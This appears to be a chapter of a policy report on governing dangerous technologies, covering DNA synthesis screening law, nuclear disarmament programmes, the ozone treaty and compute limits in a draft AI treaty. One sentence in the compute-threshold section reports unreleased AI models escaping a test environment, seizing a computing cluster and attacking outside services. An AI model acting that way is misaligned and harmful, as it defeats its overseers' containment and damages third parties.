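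Desktop synthesisers make DNA from bottled chemicals in the customer's own laboratory, without an outside supplier, so nobody else sees the order unless the machine sends it out for approval. Screening needs little computing power. SecureDNA's software can screen more than 100 letters a second on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer popular with hobbyists. But the person the machine is supposed to restrain also has physical possession of it, as with licences built into AI chips.

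Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian of Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that supports DNA screening, report in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines. They also warn that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough, because there are new ways to join short pieces of DNA. Sentinel Bio is therefore extending its work to contract laboratories, automated laboratories and sellers of live pathogens, and wants better ways to pass warnings to the police. Each addition would close another route to a weapon, but would also let the authorities see more of what biologists do.

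### The law in late 2026

In 2024 no country legally required companies to screen DNA orders. In the United States, making the smallpox virus without government permission has carried a sentence of 25 years to life since 2004, and other rules restrict who may possess certain viral genomes. These laws punish the person who makes or holds the material, but they do not require sellers to check every order.

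| | Binding duties | Guidance and voluntary screening | Pending |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Buyers with federal life-science funding must use certified suppliers; full force in October 2027 | Health department guidance for all suppliers and makers of desktop machines | S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 |
| United Kingdom | No general duty to screen | Government guidance since October 2024 | Mandatory screening is a stated government priority |
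| European Union | No EU-wide duty | IGSC members screen voluntarily | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 |
| China | No national screening policy | BGI, Tsingke and other IGSC members screen voluntarily | – |

The White House issued the new American policy on 5 November 2026. It replaces a 2024 framework that relied on suppliers' own statements. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *6 Key Actions for Compliance* (2025) lists that framework's duties, including screening orders and customers, reporting suspicious purchases and protecting the data from hackers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within three months, and they missed that deadline by fifteen months.

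Under the new policy, suppliers must screen every order of 50 letters or more with a tool that NIST has verified. NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and run surprise tests of suppliers and screening tools. A new desktop machine must refuse any job that a verified screening tool has not approved, apart from limited offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

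Three American biosecurity experts welcomed parts of the policy but criticised its limits in 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026). Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do the work. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who helped create SecureDNA, objected that the policy covers only federally funded researchers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it omits desktop machines already in use. The government encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy these back. She also said that biologists can alter existing DNA without ordering much new material, and called for more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

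The gap in private-sector coverage may be the most serious, because an attacker is unlikely to seek federal funding. A supplier with both public and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. S. 3741, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would require private-sector screening, and the House has its own bipartisan bill. Both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

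The bills have unusual support from the companies they would regulate. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter signed by American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. Mandatory screening would keep careful manufacturers from losing business to rivals that skip the checks. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026), Mehta and Hopkins warn that regulation could protect large companies from competition because they can bear the cost of new rules more easily than small ones.

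The European proposal is broader than current American policy. It would require every business that sells or manufactures synthetic DNA in the EU to screen its orders, with government audits and fines of up to 5 per cent of annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. Britain has detailed guidance but no comparable penalties. IFP cites an estimate from British research that mandatory screening in Britain would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, mostly by preventing pandemics. That estimate depends heavily on the probability of an attack that causes a pandemic, and there are no past cases from which to calculate it.

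American rules can influence suppliers elsewhere, because buyers in the United States purchase roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA. A German supplier that spoke to IFP had adopted a better screening tool so that its customers could qualify for American research grants. A Chinese company that sells only in China has no such incentive. Mehta and Hopkins add that mistrust between the United States and China can discourage suppliers from warning each other about suspicious customers, so a Chinese company may not know that an American one has turned a buyer away.

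## Removing dangerous material and the demand for it

Inspectors will have to count plutonium for as long as it exists, and suppliers will have to keep screening DNA orders while anyone might misuse them. Governments can avoid some of this work by destroying a dangerous material or giving its owners a reason not to want it. Once a power station has burned the uranium from a warhead, for example, nobody can steal that uranium or put it back into a weapon.

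Lower demand for a weapon reduces *G*, the gain from cheating in the earlier deterrence calculation. Suppose a government values a bomb at 8 and the loss from being punished at 10. Late detection deters it only if the chance of discovery is above 80 per cent. If cheap reactor fuel or a dependable ally lowers the bomb's value to 2, the chance only has to be above 20 per cent, and inspectors need to see much less of the country.

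### Buying weapons uranium

In 1991 MIT researcher Thomas Neff suggested that the United States buy the uranium from Soviet warheads and use it in power stations. The United States and Russia signed an agreement in February 1993 under which Russia would dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sell it as reactor fuel over 20 years. In *The U.S.-Russian Uranium Deal*, Pavlov and Rybachenkov call this a commercial deal that benefited both sides, unlike the aid programmes of the time.

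Russian workers cut the weapon parts into shavings, burned them to an oxide and turned the oxide into a gas. They then mixed the gas with uranium enriched to only 1.5 per cent. To bring 90 per cent uranium down to a typical fuel level of 4.4 per cent, each tonne needs

(90 − 4.4) ÷ (4.4 − 1.5) ≈ 29.5 tonnes of the weaker uranium

One tonne of weapons uranium makes about 30 tonnes of fuel, which is consistent with the 15,200 tonnes that Russia expected to produce in total. Russia could have enriched the fuel again, so the threat remained until American power stations burned it.

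American monitors had to check that Russia was not selling ordinary reactor fuel and keeping its weapons uranium. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013), they measured gamma rays through the walls of sealed containers to confirm that the weapon parts inside were highly enriched. They put seals on containers that moved between plants, and from 1999 instruments on the pipes continuously measured the gas as it was mixed. Russian monitors could visit American plants to check that the fuel did not end up in weapons. Oak Ridge Today's *Deliveries are 95 percent complete* reported that the Americans had made at least 359 visits to Russian plants.

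These checks were looser than IAEA safeguards. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999), an audit for the US Congress, found that about a third of the fuel delivered by the end of 1998 had left Russia before monitoring began at the plants. American officials had decided that getting the uranium out quickly mattered more than monitoring it. They later paid Russia $100 million in advance for its agreement to stronger checks, but they never gained access under the deal to the plants that took warheads apart. The pipe instruments were designed to measure the flow to within 20 per cent. At 30 tonnes a year, the error could reach 6 tonnes, which would be too large to detect theft reliably. This imprecision mattered less here because Russia legally kept hundreds of tonnes of weapons uranium and had little reason to steal from the sale.

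The last shipment reached the United States in December 2013, according to World Nuclear News' *Megatons to Megawatts program concludes* (2013). Pavlov and Rybachenkov estimate that Russia earned as much as $17 billion, or about $850,000 per warhead. For years, American power companies used the fuel to generate about a tenth of the country's electricity.

Commercial terms also nearly ended the deal. A 1996 American law restricted sales of the natural uranium for which Russia was owed payment, and the resulting dispute stopped deliveries for more than six months. Russia declined to extend the agreement beyond 2013 because it wanted its remaining surplus for its own power industry.

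### The Nunn–Lugar programme

The United States also paid directly for disarmament. In late 1991 Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to set aside up to $400 million to secure and destroy Soviet weapons. The programme at first supplied cranes, cutting tools and railway wagons, and later hired contractors to do the work. By 2001 Congress had authorised more than $3 billion for it. The Energy Department received about $6.4 billion more between 1993 and 2014 to protect nuclear materials, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*.

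The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2022) reproduces the Pentagon's final count:

| | Held around 1994 | Eliminated by May 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 |
| Long-range land-based missiles | 1,473 | 926 |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 |
| Ballistic missile submarines | 48 | 33 |

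A deactivated warhead has been taken out of service but not necessarily dismantled. Many of these warheads probably also supplied uranium for the American purchase, so the two programmes' totals overlap.

American officials checked the work in person and paid contractors only after accepting it. GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2001) concluded that they could account for at least 95 per cent of the aid. The rest was mostly equipment at sites Russia kept closed, such as warhead stores. Nearly every visit needed 30 days' notice, which makes little difference when checking that a submarine has been cut into pieces but matters more when checking that a fence or alarm is kept in working order.

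Russia let the main agreement expire in June 2013. By then it could afford the work itself and no longer wanted American contractors at its military sites. In late 2014, after it had annexed Crimea and relations had collapsed, it also refused further help in guarding its uranium and plutonium. These decisions did not reverse the earlier destruction of missiles, but the United States could no longer check the security of what remained.

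### Research reactors without bomb fuel

Many universities and laboratories once ran small reactors on weapons-grade uranium, often with much weaker security than a military base. Since 1978 the United States has offered their owners technical help and replacement fuel so they can switch to uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, which is impractical for a bomb. By late 2025 it had converted or confirmed the shutdown of 111 reactors and medical isotope plants, according to the Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*. The department's budget for conversion and related uranium work was $143 million in 2026.

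Reactors are hard to convert to low-enriched fuel because enough uranium-235 has to fit into the same space. Fuel enriched to 19.75 per cent needs about 4.7 times as much uranium as fuel enriched to 93 per cent to hold the same amount of uranium-235, so engineers have to develop much denser materials. NNSA's *111th reactor conversion advances nuclear nonproliferation and innovation in partnership with Japan* (2025) describes a decade of work on a research facility in Kyoto, which involved Japan, the United States, France and South Korea. Several powerful reactors in the United States and Europe are still waiting for an approved substitute fuel, which is the subject of NNSA's *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors*.

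Politics has also slowed conversion. Between 2009 and 2013 the United States aimed to convert 34 foreign reactors but fell 11 short. Officials told GAO that political and technical problems caused the shortfall. In 2019 Russia had more than 40 per cent of the civilian reactors still using highly enriched uranium, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2019).

Removing all of a country's highly enriched uranium makes inspection simpler. Inspectors no longer have to work out whether a few kilograms are missing, because finding any at all would be suspicious. *The Final Stretch* (2020), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reports that 33 countries and Taiwan had given up all of theirs by 2020. In June 2026 an international team removed the last highly enriched uranium from Venezuela's old research reactor, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA,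 EM team up to move spent fuel from Venezuela reactor* (2026).

Countries without nuclear weapons held only about 4 tonnes of the world's 1,240 tonnes of unused highly enriched uranium at the start of 2025, according to IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). About 1,100 tonnes were in weapons or available for them, nearly all in the United States and Russia. The United States ended its main programme for disposing of surplus plutonium in May 2025 and offered some of the material to industry as fuel, and Russia formally left a joint plutonium disposal agreement that October. Removing material has therefore worked much better against theft and new nuclear states than against the largest arsenals.

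### Replacing a dangerous product

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, so governments could not have controlled them by watching a few plants or buying out a few owners. The protocol succeeded largely because chemical companies could develop substitutes. A refrigerator maker with an affordable alternative has little reason to buy CFCs on the black market.

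The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, to stop manufacturers from escaping its rules by moving there, as the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains. Each new member left outsiders with fewer suppliers and customers, which gave them more reason to join. Poorer countries also got extra time to comply and money for new equipment, and every country eventually joined. The treaty's fund had allocated $4.5 billion to poorer countries by June 2026, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*.

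Air measurements revealed the most serious known violation. CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, breaks down at a predictable rate over several decades. In 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that its concentration was falling only about half as fast as before 2012, and calculated that someone was releasing roughly 13,000 extra tonnes a year. Researchers using data from stations in South Korea and Japan later traced 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China, and campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA) got 18 Chinese companies to admit using the gas. China cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell sharply after 2018, according to Axios' *UN report* (2023).

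The air stations exposed factories that no government had declared, without monitoring anyone's private life. But detection took about five years and depended on stations being downwind of the source. That delay was tolerable for the ozone layer, which changes slowly, but detection that slow would be useless against a pathogen. EIA (2025) notes that official reviews after the violation found a range of weaknesses in the treaty's institutions.

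Another problem is that the treaty exempts ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because negotiators assumed only about 0.5 per cent would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that industrial emissions are slowing the recovery. Some substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, which governments are now phasing down. Even so, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state over most of the world by about 2040, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

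### Fuel guarantees and alliances

Nuclear weapons have no such simple substitute, because governments want them for security and prestige. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries instead renounce the bomb in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament.

A country that depends on imported reactor fuel may decide to build its own enrichment plant because it fears that a supplier will cut it off in a dispute. The IAEA therefore keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members that lose their supply for political reasons. It holds 90 tonnes, roughly enough to fill one large reactor. Russia keeps a similar reserve at Angarsk. No country is known to have used either.

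The United Arab Emirates accepted this dependence. In 2009 it promised the United States that it would not enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and then built four reactors that run on imported fuel. Iran concluded from its own history that it should not rely on foreign fuel. It invested in a European enrichment company in the 1970s, but after its 1979 revolution it never received the uranium it expected. A fuel reserve can ease a real worry about supply, but it does little to dissuade a government from enriching uranium if it also wants the option of building a bomb.

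Alliances address the security motive more directly. South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew some of its troops. It gave up plans to buy a French reprocessing plant when Washington threatened to reconsider the alliance. The US guarantee worked partly because South Korea could lose it. Such a guarantee also commits the United States to risk nuclear war for another country, and it reduces demand only while the ally believes the promise. In several recent polls, about 70 per cent or more of South Koreans have favoured their country having its own nuclear weapons.

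### Libya and Ukraine

Critics say governments learned from two later cases never to disarm. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003 in return for better relations with the West. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, who was captured and killed. North Korea said at the time that the disarmament deal had been meant to prepare Libya for attack.

Libya was years away from a bomb, so keeping its programme would probably not have saved Gaddafi in 2011. The United States and Britain had also not promised to protect him from an uprising. The removal left Libya with less dangerous material when it fell into civil war, though it still had some chemical weapons stocks, which forces aligned with the United States had to secure. These replies don't fully answer the critics, because a dictator could still conclude that Gaddafi's mistake was failing to finish a bomb before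 he negotiated.

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range warheads when the Soviet Union broke up, and sent the last of them to Russia in 1996. In exchange it received American aid and Russian fuel for its power stations. The United States helped pay for the fuel with an advance on the uranium purchase. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain also promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to attack it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022.

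The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep nuclear weapons to deter Russia. Bill Clinton, who as president had pressed Ukraine to give them up, said in 2023 that he regretted it and that Russia would not have invaded a nuclear-armed Ukraine. Defenders of the agreement reply that Moscow controlled the launch codes and that Ukraine could not easily have maintained the warheads. Ukrainian engineers might eventually have solved these problems, but their country was nearly bankrupt and would have faced isolation, and perhaps a Russian attack, while they worked.

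Ukraine probably had no safe way to keep a usable arsenal, but the critics are right that the promise it received was weak. The memorandum did not oblige anyone to fight for Ukraine. It committed the signatories to seek help from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, only if someone threatened or attacked Ukraine with nuclear weapons. Ukraine got its fuel and money within a few years, but it needed the protection to last for decades after it gave up its bargaining power. Governments can immediately pay a country that disarms, but they can't easily prove that they will still defend it 30 years later.

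### What cannot be bought back

Removing a dangerous material works best when its owners have a good substitute or will accept money or protection in exchange for it, and when others cannot easily make more. Weapons-grade uranium is hard to make because enrichment is slow and expensive. CFCs are easier to make, but atmospheric measurements reveal large-scale production.

Information is different, because its owner can sell it and keep a copy. Smallpox survives officially in only two laboratories, one American and one Russian. Governments have argued for decades about destroying those stocks, but doing so would no longer guarantee that smallpox was gone. Scientists have published the virus's genetic sequence, and in 2017 a Canadian team announced that it had built the related horsepox virus from purchased DNA.

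The same problem applies to an AI model whose weights anyone can download, though not to the chips that run it. *Chips for Peace*, a 2024 proposal by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, therefore offers continuing benefits instead of a single payment. The United States and its allies would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits with other countries, and work together to stop outsiders from undercutting the rules. A supplier can withdraw access to a model much faster than it can take back a reactor, which makes the bargain easier to enforce. But the risk of being cut off also gives customers a reason to build their own models, just as it makes countries distrust imported nuclear fuel.

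## What happens when the technology becomes cheap

Governments can count AI chips because training an advanced model still takes thousands of them. If better methods let a few ordinary computers train one, the chips would become almost as hard to control as the batteries in Bostrom's thought experiment. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a useful test case because its limits depend on chip counts and its drafters expected those limits to weaken. The drafters, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, want to halt progress towards superintelligence (AI that outperforms people at every mental task) for decades if necessary.

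### The draft treaty's limits

The draft measures training in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers submit code and data in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and need consent from both American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |
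| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Anyone who owns a group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep it at a declared site that is open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Seven of Nvidia's newer B200 chips have about the same power.

At half its peak speed, an H100 performs about 5 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second, so one chip would take about eight months to reach 10²² FLOP. Sixteen chips would reach that total in two weeks, about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, and 10²⁴ in four years. Scher and colleagues halve these times because they assume 8-bit operations, which the chip performs twice as fast.

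A group with 16 chips in a rented office could break the approval rule within weeks without any inspector seeing it, but would need years to reach the computing limit set by the outright ban. Better training methods make that ban less protective. If training becomes six times as efficient over a year, a year-long run using the new methods would match what previously took 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The group would then have matched a banned model with only a quarter of the banned amount of computing.

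That result would not be dangerous in itself, since anyone can already download DeepSeek's V3 model, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the ban below the level they thought dangerous, partly to allow for better methods. The limit on further training leaves a smaller margin, because 16 chips could reach that limit of 10²³ FLOP in about five months.

### How fast the requirements are falling

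Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put the factor at about six. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of ability. Epoch AI explains that researchers then compare models' positions on this scale with the computing each model used, and attribute gains that extra computing cannot explain to better software. One number cannot describe everything a model does, and outsiders often have to guess how much computing a company used.

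Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that those guesses have typically been too high for the company's models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If Ho and colleagues' data include similar overestimates for recent models, efficiency has improved faster than they calculated. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

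Anthropic now considers 10²⁶ FLOP too high a threshold for regulating large developers and has proposed 10²⁵ since June. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish gave this incident as an example of what the higher threshold misses.

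On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for treaties that rely on checking computing power. The AI Futures Project's plan, for example, would let developers publish new methods, assuming that governments were watching every cluster large enough to use them. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, not necessarily all, so the strongest may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

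A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is still 100 times the draft treaty's limit and 400 times what 16 H100s can do in a year. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, a group with 16 H100s could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model from 2026 after about three and a third years. With threefold annual improvement, it would take about five and a half years.

The trend may have sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 OpenAI models for the evaluation group METR. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before it is trained to follow instructions. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. OpenAI may also have used more computing power, so this does not mean that efficiency is improving seven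 times as fast.

Another LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that the drop may be a one-off. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up this stage of training, and its president described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Both explanations fit the few months of data available, so extrapolating the steeper line would be unwise.

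A small group may also gain less from new methods than large companies do. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little, or even do harm, in small training runs. In his made-up example, one technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. If a sixfold gain at a large company were only twofold for the group with 16 chips, the group's year of work would match 5 × 10²³ FLOP at the old efficiency, which is half the ban's threshold instead of one and a half times it.

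A cap on training might also slow research, because developers could no longer make the large runs needed to show that some methods work. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers this possible but notes that METR sees no bottlenecks ahead. The draft treaty's margin would probably last longer than the sixfold figure suggests, but nobody has measured how much longer.

### Weights, answers and published methods

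A small group does not have to train a model from scratch if it can download one. A one-terabyte file of model weights takes a little over two hours to copy over a fast home connection of one gigabit a second. Running the model takes far fewer chips than training it. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many with weights that anyone could download. They accept that no treaty could stop people from using these models, and would try to stop only large modifications.

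Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, spreads abilities without anyone stealing the original model's weights. The company selling access can limit how many questions each customer asks and look for groups of accounts that seem to be collecting training data. But any answer that helps an honest customer can also help train a rival model.

Published methods spread most easily. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a public paper in 2017, so any developer could use it immediately. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the threefold annual rate.

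Securing weights still helps if a company does it before the first leak. While the only copies are on its own computers, the company can refuse dangerous requests, close accounts and withdraw a model that turns out to be unsafe. A 2026 report by the think tank IFP on automated AI research recommends that American agencies agree on standards for protecting weights from theft, test them in a government facility, and help companies counter distillation.

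Withholding publication can also slow the spread of a technology, though it has not always worked. In 1940 American physicists kept secret a measurement showing that very pure graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists tested less pure graphite, rejected it, and depended on scarce heavy water instead. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. Secrecy works best when few people know the result and others have a plausible wrong answer to believe. AI companies can keep their newest methods secret, but thousands of researchers move between them and many are working on the same problems.

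### Lower limits or less research

If methods keep improving, a treaty can preserve its original level of safety by lowering its limits at the same rate:

new limit = old limit ÷ (yearly efficiency gain)^years

Applied to the 16 chips that a person could keep without inspection, this gives:

| Years after the treaty starts | H100s allowed if efficiency triples each year | H100s allowed if it rises sixfold each year |
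|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.07 |

Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, has about a third of an H100's processing power, as export controls measure it. The limit would fall to a single such card in a little over two years at the sixfold rate, or three and a half years at the threefold rate. Inspectors would then have to find and monitor computers in private homes. Scher and colleagues similarly write that any "non-draconian" system of checks would survive only a few years of such progress.

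Limits based on a model's abilities would not need this constant adjustment. Scher and colleagues would prefer them, but say that nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan is sympathetic but warns that the measure has drawbacks, including that it ignores what models learn in later training. Such limits would also depend on developers reporting their results, so they could not replace a limit on hidden clusters.

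The draft treaty would therefore also restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose models, training spread across unmonitored sites, kinds of AI beyond machine learning, and more advanced chips. An international body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. People could not fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, could continue.

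Even a research ban that some people evade could help a lot. If it slowed efficiency gains to a factor of 1.5 a year, the chip limit would take about nine and a half years to fall to one gaming card. Under the draft, the ban would start with funding and publication, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs.

### Watching the researchers

To check that a rival had stopped its research, governments would need to know what its scientists were doing. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese officials could interview people who had worked in restricted fields, and the researcher's own government could observe. The treaty organisation could also monitor these people's employment and whereabouts, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Each country's intelligence agencies would look for secret projects. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum.

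How many people this would affect depends on the definition of a researcher:

| Group | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| People essential to the most advanced models | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at the leading AI companies | About 5,000 |
| People who attend the main AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of the main chip companies | About 1 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

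Scher and colleagues defend the research ban as unwelcome but necessary. If governments limit only computing, AI can keep improving through better methods, and a sudden advance like the transformer could make the chip limits ineffective with little warning. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify strong measures, and they hope to keep the ban narrow enough to do negligible harm outside AI. Privacy is another argument for the ban, because watching 5,000 specialists intrudes on far fewer people than inspecting every powerful home computer.

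The civil liberties objection is that these specialists would lose their privacy because of what they know, even though no one suspects them of a crime. A ban on teaching and publishing also restricts speech. The draft cites an American precedent, the 1946 law that makes some information about nuclear weapons secret even when a private citizen discovers it, but acknowledges that courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. Its precedent for tracking researchers is weaker still, because the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994, reduced the risk from former Soviet weapons scientists mainly by giving them peaceful work.

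The head of the treaty organisation could also immediately widen the definition of restricted research for 30 days if delay posed a security risk, and the American and Chinese governments would decide whether to keep the change. Under the draft, anyone who does unauthorised AI work above its limits is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. A government could misuse these powers to silence a troublesome scientist, and could cite the treaty as a respectable reason to follow that person's movements.

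The objection seems strongest against tracking individuals. Large laboratories need paid staff, chips and buildings, so governments could enforce much of a research ban through institutions without tracking individual researchers. Tracking would matter most against small groups, and Scher and colleagues admit that work on a new kind of AI might need only a few researchers and common hardware. To find them, governments would have to monitor a much larger population, and might still miss them. A 10 per cent risk of extinction would justify this monitoring only if the monitoring lowered the risk.

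Automation weakens the case for watching researchers. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could contribute much to superintelligence research. IFP now reports that Anthropic's models significantly outperform people at one such research task, speeding up the training of AI models, in the same amount of time. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028. Interviews with scientists would reveal little about research done by software, so inspectors would rely more on checking what chips compute, including when they run finished models.

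### Surveillance that reveals less

One way to reduce the intrusion is to let officials learn only the answer to an agreed question. The computer scientist Andrew Trask and colleagues developed this idea in 2020 under the name "structured transparency". For example, a dog trained to smell explosives can show police whether a suitcase contains a bomb without revealing anything about the owner's clothes or letters. Such a system has to keep the raw data and any unnecessary results private, let others confirm that the data and the answer are genuine, and control who may change the question.

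SecureDNA and the neutron test for warheads both check an item without revealing its confidential details. Sellers of AI chips could do the same by encrypting their sales records and jointly computing each customer's total, revealing a name only if the total exceeded the treaty's limit. Officials could then find someone who had exceeded the limit by buying four chips from each of five shops, without seeing anyone else's purchases.

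The method needs a question with a clear answer, such as whether a person owns more than 16 H100s, and so cannot be used to ask whether someone is close to a dangerous discovery. It also becomes more intrusive as the limit falls. If the limit were one gaming card, the sales system would correctly report every owner, and officials would have to examine how each of them used the computer. Cryptography can hide data from officials, but it cannot stop a later government from changing the question.

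Nielsen would extend such guarantees to a whole system of surveillance. His "provably beneficial surveillance" would detect and suppress catastrophic threats while preserving freedoms at least as good as today's, including many kinds of privacy and the ability to pursue most science. By "provable" he means mathematical proof where possible and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He prefers this goal to provably safe AI, which he thinks would work only if the people building the most powerful systems were well intentioned.

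Nielsen is optimistic partly because people have tried few ways of organising surveillance. Most surveillance agencies have had weak outside oversight and no effective competition, and they rarely divide the work among organisations with different motives. He also observes that Apple knows more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens, yet serious abuses seem rare. But he is still extremely hesitant to accept the ubiquitous surveillance that Bostrom describes, and suspects there are other solutions.

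The comparison with Apple is less reassuring than it looks, because Apple answers to courts and can lose customers to other companies, whereas nobody can switch to a different police force. Nielsen himself describes surveillance as a natural monopoly, so competition would be a difficult safeguard to provide. Splitting control among several bodies would help, but a determined government could replace their leaders. His proposal is worth researching, but governments could not rely on it today.

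### Buying time for defence

Controls that eventually fail can still be useful if defenders get a dangerous capability before attackers do. IFP recommends stricter controls on chips and chipmaking machines to extend the American lead, and investment in cybersecurity and protection against biological attacks. If automated research became too risky, IFP would encourage companies to move chips and staff from that work to safety research, defences and useful products.

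In the earlier calculation, a group with 16 chips would take about three years and four months to match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP if efficiency rose sixfold a year. During that time, software companies could use the original model to find and repair weaknesses in their products, and governments could improve ventilation and stockpile masks. But another advance as large as the transformer would shorten this period by about 13 months, and a leak of the model's weights could end it immediately. Governments would therefore have to begin these preparations while the capability was still expensive.

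Scher and colleagues doubt that defence can be enough. They expect at least one future technology to be both catastrophic and too difficult to defend against, and point out that attackers may get a head start even where defence eventually wins. That head start is a serious problem in biology, where desktop DNA synthesisers could make attacks cheaper and vaccination is slow. It is less serious in software because a company can send a patch to all its customers within days, although many hospitals and factories are slow to install patches.

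Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, calls the hardest cases "dominant recipes for ruin", meaning cheap, simple ways to cause a catastrophe that would be extremely hard to stop whatever defences people had built. He knows of none today, but thinks some form of self-replicating machine is a plausible candidate. For other threats, he argues, the danger depends partly on the order of invention, such as whether a good missile shield arrives before or after many countries have long-range missiles. Controls can help the shield arrive first, but they could only delay a catastrophe from a dominant recipe unless governments also suppressed the research that led to it.
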